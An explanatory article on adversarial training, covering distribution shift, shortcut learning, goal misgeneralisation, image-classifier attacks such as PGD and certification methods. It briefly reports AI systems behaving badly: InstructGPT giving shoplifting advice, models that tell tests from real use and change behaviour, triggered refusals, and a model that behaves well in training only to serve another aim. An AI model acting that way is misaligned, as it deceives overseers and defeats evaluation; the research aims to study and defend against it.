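# Adversarial training for finding where a neural network generalises badly, and its limits

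## What does it mean for a neural network to generalise badly?

In adversarial training, an adversary, which may be a person, a program or another network, searches for inputs or situations that a neural network handles wrongly, and developers then train the network to handle them correctly. The method addresses a common problem in which a network does very well on data like its training data but badly on other data, and ordinary tests often don't reveal the difference.

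A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often millions or billions, that turns an input such as an image or a sentence into an output such as a label or a reply. Training changes those numbers in small steps so that the outputs score better. In supervised learning, the score comes from comparing the outputs with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses an agent's actions in an environment, and the score is a numerical reward for those actions. The learned rule for choosing actions is called a policy. In both cases, nobody writes the rule for turning inputs into outputs. Training finds one that scores well on the training examples, and generalisation is how well that rule performs on other inputs.

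### Held-out tests and distribution shift

Developers usually check how well a network generalises with a held-out test. They split their data at random, train on one part and measure performance on the other. A network that has merely memorised its training examples, a fault called overfitting, does badly on the held-out part. But the random split also means that both parts come from the same distribution, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The training distribution describes how likely different inputs or situations are to occur in training, and the deployment distribution describes how likely they are to occur in real use. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. A held-out score estimates average performance under the training distribution, so it applies to deployment only to the extent that the two distributions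 match.

Medical image classifiers can lose much of their accuracy on images from new places. *NeuroPlast*, a study of small image classifiers, trained a network on chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou and tested it, unchanged, on X-rays from Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. The network still caught 99.4% of the pneumonia cases, but it now wrongly flagged about four in ten healthy people. A skin-cancer classifier trained on images from Vienna fell from 81.7% to 65.2% in Barcelona, where it missed more than four in five melanomas. The drop can be much smaller. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found lower performance on outside data in all six studies it covered, but the model in one of them lost only about a percentage point (92.3% to 91.1%) after training on good data from several hospitals.

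The same gap appears in text. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined classifiers that flag malicious prompts to language models, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. A representative classifier scored 0.997 on held-out prompts from the datasets it had trained on, but 0.912 when the whole test dataset was left out of training. The share of pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose roughly thirtyfold. Held-out tests are still useful for comparing models. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the ranking of image classifiers in the 2010s carried over well from one dataset to another, but their accuracy figures did not.

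### The mouse and the cheese

Geirhos and colleagues trace many such failures to shortcuts, meaning decision rules that pass the held-out test but fail on data that differ systematically from it. In their toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with this layout easily, but dropped to random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their positions. Position and shape fit the training pictures equally well, so the network could not have inferred from them that shape was the intended rule. In a less artificial case, a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. It combined this with each hospital's rate of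 pneumonia to make fairly good predictions, though it had learned little about pneumonia.

A network that controls an agent can also learn a shortcut about what to aim for. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, which in training is nearly always in the top-left corner. "Go to the top-left corner" is therefore a proxy goal, an unintended goal that calls for the same behaviour in most training situations. If the mouse learns the proxy goal and then meets a maze with the cheese in the middle, it may run skilfully past walls and dead ends to an empty corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts capably in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

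Training can leave the error in place because the error may barely lower the training score. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes and is worth one point. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.999 points, and a mouse that always finds the cheese averages 1. Real training stops short of the best possible score, so it may produce either mouse, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this claim. A held-out test drawn from the same mazes would barely distinguish the two. In deployment, with the cheese somewhere else in most mazes, the mouse that runs to the corner mostly fails, while the other still succeeds. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same pattern in medical imaging, language processing and genomics, where a single training procedure can yield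 many models with equally good held-out scores that behave very differently in use.

The two mice have similar average-case performance, which weights every maze by how often it occurs. Worst-case performance is a mouse's lowest result across a stated set of mazes. It differs greatly between the two, and for the corner-running mouse it is zero. High average skill does not by itself improve the worst case. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, pointed to superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which remained highly vulnerable to an adversary.

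### Demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation

The mouse example is adapted from a real experiment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, using simple video games with newly generated levels each round. In one, a mouse trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner ignored cheese placed elsewhere and went to that corner. A mouse trained with the cheese scattered over a small region around the corner still favoured the corner, even though going there no longer always led to the cheese. In the game CoinRun, an agent learned to dodge enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin that was always at the far right. When the coin was moved, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Another experiment rewarded an agent for opening chests, which required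 keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, including those for which no chest remained.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both an incapable and a capable way. It had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing sensible. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner efficiently around the obstacles, collected repeated penalties, and scored far below an agent moving at random. The effect can also occur without reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with two unknown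 quantities that the model had to get from the user. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" before giving an answer.

A network's "goal" here is a description of its behaviour. Shah and colleagues require only that the network perform a task other than the intended one well in the new situation, and that it still have the abilities the intended task needs, so that a little further tuning would get it to do that task. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, that it seeks some goal or that it follows a fixed routine. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of goal-seeking for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost. The method becomes intractable in larger environments.

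Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to show this failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice. It can also be easy to prevent. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. The behaviour of agents outside training also seems far from random. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek particular coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, most of which they had never encountered together. Simple scores for how much each agent favoured each object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted which object it chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from a first round of training persisted through a second round with a different target. It is harder to predict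 which preference an agent will form. Shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to seek a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

### Benign and malign failures

All of these failures can be classed as benign or malign, a distinction the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2018. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it meets a situation it cannot handle. In a malign failure, it competently pursues an unintended goal. The agent stuck in its upside-down world failed benignly, and the mouse in the empty corner failed malignly, although its failure involved no malice or harm. Benign failures can still be disastrous when the stakes are high, as when a car does not recognise an oncoming vehicle.

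Developers should respond differently to an agent that acts incompetently than to one that competently pursues the wrong goal. More general skill will usually help the incompetent agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is worth achieving. If its model of what is worth achieving is wrong, a better model of the world will help it plan more effectively for the wrong goal.

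Christiano added that the line is not always clear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. A slight error in the prediction is plain incompetence, but it makes the search optimise hard for something the person does not want. *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful* describes another borderline case, a model that does not count a gunshot wound as an injury. The model may lack an adequate concept of injury, which would be a failure of ability. Or it may have the concept but have learned a narrower category than its designers meant, because nearly all the injuries in its training data involved swords and knives. The essay suggests asking whether greater ability would make the problem better or worse, and leans towards better in this case.

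### Where the failures come from

Unfamiliar inputs are the most obvious source of bad generalisation. The mouse was trained on few or no mazes with cheese in the middle, and the skin-cancer classifier was trained on no images from Barcelona. A larger sample from the training distribution helps little, since most of it would resemble the existing training data.

A network can also fail rarely on familiar kinds of input. If a language model gives a dangerous reply to one request in ten million, a test with 10,000 requests will almost certainly find nothing, while a billion requests in deployment will produce about a hundred such replies. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued that standard testing of reinforcement-learning agents is highly inefficient at detecting rare catastrophes and can create a false sense of safety. Testing more inputs does help find these failures, and extrapolation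 may partly replace the extra tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad reply, then used the highest of these probabilities to forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

Other failures depend on a trigger, a feature of the input that switches on a behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced such a failure in a small language model. They gave it identical multiple-choice questions under two labels, A and B, and first trained it to imitate a mixture of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. Then they rewarded correct answers on A alone. Accuracy rose from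 0.40 to 0.63 on A and fell from 0.40 to zero on B, because the model now always behaved as Alice. It was still able to answer questions labelled B, and testing it only on questions labelled A would not have revealed the refusals, however many were used.

This model was built to fail, and Barzdukas and colleagues do not expect natural failures to look much like it. But any sign that distinguishes tests from real use could act as a trigger, even if nobody planted it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, warns that some models can already tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Developers may be unable to produce some triggers before deployment.

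### What an adversary adds

Random testing finds inputs where the shortcut and the intended rule lead to different behaviour about as often as the training distribution contains them. An adversary searches for these inputs, such as a cow on a beach for a classifier that relies on grass, or a maze with the cheese far from the corner for the mouse. An adversarial example is an input chosen because the target model (the network under test or in training) handles it wrongly. The CoinRun researchers did not need an adversary because they already knew which feature to vary. Developers usually do not know this, and Shah and colleagues describe anticipating every relevant kind of variety before deployment as a core difficulty.

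Which errors are worth finding depends on the suspected fault. *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful* argues that if the fault is a shortcut, even a harmless error is worth finding, provided it helps the model learn the right pattern. If the model is simply incompetent, the errors with the worst consequences are the most worth finding. If the model may be behaving well in training only because this serves some other aim, it is enough to catch it misbehaving once, in a situation staged to look like an opportunity to do so.

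Developers can use an adversary to test a network or to train it. In testing, they leave the network unchanged and use the failures the adversary finds as evidence about it. A single failure refutes the claim that the network has none. In training, they turn the inputs that caused failures into new examples. The mouse, for instance, practises in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so running to the corner no longer gets it the cheese. Later success in those same mazes is weak evidence that the problem is fixed in general, because the mouse has practised on them. A fair test therefore needs a new search for failures.

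Both uses need a judge, a person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Judging is trivial in the maze, where a few lines of code can check whether the mouse reached the cheese, but it can be very hard with language. Shah and colleagues considered InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers had trained it to be harmless. They suspected that this was goal misgeneralisation and that the model had learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people who rated its answers in training had been told to put helpfulness above harmlessness and may well have preferred such an answer, in which case the model had learned what they rewarded. A judge's mistakes lead to miscounted failures in a test, and they do more damage in training because the network learns them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is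 reliable in the rare mazes where the two goals lead to different behaviour, but concede that in practice rewards may be wrong in such corner cases, which are the ones an adversary seeks out.

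## How does adversarial training work when inputs may change only slightly?

Researchers have studied adversarial training most closely for image classifiers, with an adversary that may change each image only slightly. A slight change should not alter the correct label, so the judge only has to compare the network's output with that label. The adversary can also search efficiently, because an image is a list of numbers, and for each number the adversary can calculate whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's error. Searches over arbitrary text have neither advantage and need other methods.

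### How tiny changes add up

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found adversarial examples for every image network they studied. They took an image and a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change that made the network output that label. They succeeded on every image they tried, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. After such changes, one network labelled a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Random noise did far less damage. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of about 1 per pixel left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

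Some of the altered images also fooled networks they weren't made for, including networks trained on entirely different pictures. The share that did so ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why small changes can flip a label, which is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses one label if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an image scores 0.5. The adversary may change each input by 0.1. It lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, so each change takes 0.001 off the score. Together, the 1,000 changes lower the score by 1, from 0.5 to −0.5,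 and the label flips.

In general, the adversary can move the score by ε × m × n, where ε is the largest change allowed to each input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. If an image has many pixels, the adversary can therefore move the score a lot even when ε is tiny. Random changes move the score much less because they mostly cancel out. If the adversary in the example chose the direction of each change by tossing a coin, the score would typically move by only about 0.03.

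Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. This argument led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs very little computation. It uses the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient gives the direction in which each pixel must move to raise the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. One MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way. After training on an equal mixture of normal and altered images, a network of the same kind misclassified 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size had almost no effect, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still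 81.4%.

The attack's success does not prove the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave between an image and its adversarial version, and found that they apply many different linear rules along the way, whereas the explanation assumes a single one. The sum above shows that many inputs and a linear rule are enough to produce adversarial examples, but this is at best a partial explanation for deep networks.

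### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described attack and training as two halves of one optimisation problem. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ (the network's adjustable numbers) that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small, where x is an image and y its correct label. Adversarial training instead looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

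min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the image and S is the set of allowed changes. Most studies let each pixel value change by at most ε. The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside is the training. If training brought the worst-case loss on an image close to zero, no attack using allowed changes could fool the network on that image.

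Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it in small steps. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, they used pixel values from 0 to 255 and set ε to 8. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The adversary takes some training images and shifts each pixel value by a random amount within the limit.
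2. It holds the network fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. This is gradient ascent on the input.
3. It moves any value that has gone too far back to the edge of the allowed set. If a pixel started at 100 and has reached 109, it goes back to 108. This is the projection.
4. It repeats the gradient step and the projection, seven times in all.
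5. The training program now holds the altered images fixed, pairs them with their original labels, and changes the network's parameters slightly so that the loss on them falls.

The next round starts a new attack, because the updated network may already handle the old adversarial examples. The attack in steps 1 to 4 is called projected gradient descent (PGD), since raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

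Step 5 lowers the loss on the adversary's current changes, but the adversary will respond to the new parameters with different ones. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation theory, shows that the step also lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the adversary has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but in the experiments the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

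A more serious worry is that PGD might stop at an input that raises the loss only a little and miss one that raises it much more. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any other attack that relies on gradients alone, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

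Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On MNIST, where they allowed changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the figures were 98.8% and 89.3%. Accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply when the changes slightly exceeded the limit used in training. Network size also mattered, because a robust network has to give the same label throughout a small region around each image, which can take a much more complicated boundary between classes than separating the images alone. Very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

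The method also takes a lot of compute, because each attack step requires another pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the compute for a training step with a ten-step attack at about nine times that of an ordinary training step.

### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Any measured figure is an upper limit, since a better attack can only lower it. The results for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues show how much the choice of attack matters:

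| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step, computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 85.6% |
| One step, computed on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Someone who had tested only the images computed on the ordinary copy would have concluded that attacks lower this network's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Weak attacks also cause problems in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large one-step changes, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of altered images but showed no robustness against PGD.

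A defence can also score well by disabling the search for adversarial examples. Gradient-based attacks work only if the gradient points towards worse inputs. Some defences make the gradient vanish or point the wrong way, which makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini demonstrated such a case in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A defence published at a leading security conference had an accuracy of 92% on normal CIFAR-10 images. Under the attack supplied with its code, accuracy rose to about 100% on the images tested, so the attack was clearly not working. Carlini reasoned that following the gradient in the opposite direction should reduce accuracy. He changed one character of the code to do this, and accuracy fell to 5%.

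This was an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Standard attacks had been a poor substitute, and defenders' own adaptive attacks have often been inadequate too. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks, and broke many of them with new ones.

Some results show that an attack was faulty even when there is no better attack for comparison. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier study that reported 70% accuracy against an adversary that could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With changes of just over 0.5, an adversary can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. The study's attack must therefore have missed changes that would have lowered the accuracy.

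### How robust the best classifiers are now

RobustBench is a public leaderboard meant to make the figures comparable. It tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and restricts which kinds of defence may enter, because some only disable gradient-based attacks. Designers may tune their defences to a fixed test, so the organisers also invite adaptive attacks and want to display the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network.

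*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the leaderboard from July 2026 and lists the most robust CIFAR-10 network at 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images. The allowed change is 8/255 of the brightness range, the same as in 2017. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual limit is half that. On a sample of 1,000 images, one of the strongest ImageNet networks scores 62.3% under AutoAttack and 79.7% without it.

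Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen considerably since 2017, but progress has slowed. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini described roughly steady gains up to 2020 and a plateau afterwards, despite some 9,000 papers on the topic. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record from 71% to 74% in 2024, and the leading entry in Bunzel's survey is only about a point higher. The survey has no CIFAR-10 entries from after 2024.

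That leading entry uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which makes an adversarially trained network ignore small deviations of its internal values from their averages, so that small changes to the image have less effect. This may also flatten the gradients an attack relies on, so adaptive tests would be especially informative.

Robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The best non-robust classifiers reach 99.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but much of their lead over robust ones comes from differences in design. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. The robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

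Larger networks and more training data would improve robustness only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificially generated data, and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They also predict that reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their record network used a little over 10^21 operations, so this forecast extrapolates about nine orders of magnitude beyond anything they trained, and the exact figure is unreliable.

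They then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. In this small study, people also disagreed with some of the original labels, and their accuracy was about 90%. Some changes had altered what the picture appeared to show, so that an image labelled "horse", for instance, no longer looked like one. The assumption that the label stays the same fails for roughly a tenth of the attacked images, and the benchmark counts reasonable answers as errors, so a score of 75% should be compared with a ceiling of about 90%.

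### What the examples revealed about features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

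Suppose a faint texture measures +0.05 in dog pictures and −0.05 in cat pictures, and the adversary can shift it by 0.1. The texture identifies the animal perfectly in normal pictures, but the adversary can reverse its sign in every one. The shape of the ears might measure +1 or −1, so the same shift would not change its sign. Ordinary training does not reward the network for relying on the ears instead of the texture.

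To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels looked wrong. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog so slightly that a person would still see a dog but an ordinary network would see a cat, and then label it "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on normal, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy was 63.3% when they chose the new labels at random. It was 43.7% when they always relabelled each class as the same other class, so that what a person would see in the images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the normal images gave 95.3%. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats.

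In a complementary experiment, researchers reconstructed the training images using only the features that an adversarially trained network relied on. A new network trained on these images without an adversary was fairly robust. The vulnerability therefore comes partly from the data. This also helps explain why adversarial examples carry over from one network to another, since different networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same patterns.

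Like the shortcuts that Geirhos and colleagues described, these features work on held-out test data. Adversarial training discourages a network from using them, because relying on a pattern the adversary can reverse no longer lowers the loss. The network therefore loses some useful information, which is one reason it is less accurate on unaltered images.

The account is incomplete, as Ilyas and colleagues point out. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns, so a network trained on them learns nothing about real images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are generally useful, because the experiments extracted them from networks trained by supervised learning. The relabelling results still show that some adversarial changes carry real information about the classes, though adversarial examples may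 also have other causes.

Depriving a network of non-robust features does not necessarily make it rely on the features people use. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, for example with one choosing "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels. Each classifier matched an individual person's choice about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice at least 85% of the time.

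The classifiers' average agreement with people had to be 50%, because the two classifiers gave opposite answers on every picture and exactly one of them could match the person. The experiment could have shown that one classifier was much closer to people than the others, but it did not. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Resistance to small changes evidently makes a network's categories only partly like people's.

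### From training images to test images

The min-max objective covers small regions around the training images. A new photograph of a cat usually differs from every training photograph by far more than ε, so the adversary never searched the region around it. The network has to generalise both in labelling the new photograph correctly and in keeping that label stable under small changes. Just as it can memorise the training labels, it can learn stability that is specific to the training images, which researchers call robust overfitting.

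When Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, enlarged a network for CIFAR-10 from 64 million to 256 million parameters, its accuracy on unaltered test images rose from 81.5% to 85.0%. They also measured the share of images that the network classified correctly with a proof that no change up to a certain size would alter the label. But for the largest changes they considered, this share fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attributed the fall to the small training set. When they added artificially generated images, the larger network's share rose to 54.9%.

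Training a network to keep its labels stable under small input changes therefore seems to require more data than training it to label unaltered images correctly. The original CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, while Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated ones for their record-setting network. The quality of the generated images also mattered, and the group's formulas predict that more realistic images would make networks more robust.

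### What a certificate adds

A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but we can conclude very little from a failed one. A certificate is a proof that no change in the allowed set alters the network's label for a given image. If attacks succeed on 40 of 100 images and another 35 have certificates, we don't know whether an allowed change could alter the label of the remaining 25.

A certificate for the linear classifier with 1,000 weights takes one line of arithmetic. If the adversary can change each input by at most 0.04, it can move the score by at most 0.4, so a score of 0.5 stays positive. A deep network is harder to analyse because its many layers interact.

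Interval bound propagation is the general method that needs the least computation, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). It starts with the range of values each input can take and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output. If the correct label scores higher than every other label throughout the final range, the method certifies the image.

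The ranges can be much too wide. Many networks use a component called a ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Consider a tiny network that computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1

for an input x between −1 and 1, where a positive y means the right label. The first two terms always cancel, so y is always 0.1 and the network never fails. Interval bound propagation finds that each ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, but does not keep track of the fact that both depend on the same x. It therefore allows the first term to be 0 while the second is 1, and arrives at a lowest possible value of 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9. Since that is negative, the method certifies nothing. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes the general problem, in which loose bounds lead a verifier to reject images on which the network is in fact robust. The absence of a certificate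 is no more proof of a failure than a failed attack is proof of safety.

An exact method would check each case separately. Both terms are zero when x is negative and cancel when x is positive, so y is 0.1 either way, which completes the proof. But every ReLU that can be either on or off may double the number of cases, and 100 of them can produce about 10^30. Good algorithms rule out many cases at once, but deciding whether a failure exists is NP-complete, and the time every known algorithm takes grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

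Randomised smoothing gets around this by certifying a different classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and outputs the label that the network chooses most often. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning label has a probability p above one half, no change smaller than

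R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The size of a change here is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the curve to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is 0.64. With p = 0.99, R rises to 1.16.

Since p is estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. A radius of 1.9 under the same conditions would take 100,000 copies of a single image. More noise also increases the radius for a given p, but it makes the images harder to classify. The certificate applies only to the outcome of the vote, so the original network may still fail on its own.

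Other certificates use a Lipschitz bound, a number K that limits how much a network's score can change for each unit of change in its input. If the sign of the score determines the label, and the score is 0.5 with K = 1, no input change smaller than 0.5 can alter the label. Multiplying the bounds of the layers gives a bound for the whole network, but the product can grow quickly. Ten layers with a bound of 2 each give K = 1,024, which reduces the guaranteed distance for the same score to less than 0.0005. Hu and colleagues avoid this by building their networks from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs, which keeps K at 1.

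The method has been used to certify ImageNet networks with one and two billion parameters, apparently the largest so far with certificates of this kind. Most earlier systems had at most 32 million. Separate versions were trained for two sizes of change. For changes up to 36/255 (about 0.14), the two-billion-parameter network was correct and certified on 41.2% of test images, and correct on 57.0% of unchanged images. For changes up to 1, the figures were 22.4% and 41.0%.

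These percentages are not directly comparable with the 62.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet, because the allowed changes differ. The standard attack may change every pixel value by up to 4/255. Changing every value by that much in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels produces a Euclidean change of about 6.1, well outside either certified distance. A certificate at distance 1 therefore does not cover most of the changes the attack can make, though it covers some that the attack cannot, such as a large change to a single pixel.

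## Can the training situations themselves be chosen by an adversary?

An adversary has to choose the maze itself to expose the mouse's proxy goal, because slight changes to each pixel cannot move the cheese from the corner to the middle. More generally, an adversary can choose the training distribution so that the network trains on the situations it currently handles worst.

### Training on the worst group

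In the simplest version, researchers divide the training data into groups and the adversary chooses among them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tried this on three tasks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In one task, Waterbirds, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite photographs. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the network can classify most images correctly from the background alone. The four combinations of bird and background are the groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

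Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and those 56 images contribute little more than 1% of it. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the highest average loss that any distribution in a stated set can produce. If the set contains every mixture of the groups, the objective is

min over θ of [ max over groups g of the average of L(θ, x, y) within group g ]

where θ again stands for the network's parameters and L for the loss. The adversary only has to consider single groups, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest of them. A wider set of distributions would cover more shifts, but training may then concentrate on distributions that would never occur.

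The new objective did little by itself. The networks were large enough to classify nearly all training examples correctly in every group, so the loss was close to zero everywhere and the adversary could barely raise it by choosing among groups. The networks still often failed on new examples from the rare groups. The objective helped much more when combined with methods that kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, such as stopping training early. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test examples. CelebA is a hair-colour task in which blond men are rare. MultiNLI is a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, in which words such as "never" are the shortcut.

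| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, full training | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Worst-group loss, full training | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Worst-group loss, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Early stopping made the ordinary networks worse on the rare groups in both image tasks. A network that cannot fit all its training examples tends to fit the rare groups poorly if it is trained to minimise average loss. The networks trained to minimise the worst group's loss did better on that group, but their average accuracy was one to three percentage points lower.

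The method requires a group label for every training example, though not for test examples. Someone must therefore suspect before training that the network could rely on the background, and the adversary cannot find a shortcut that the group labels don't capture.

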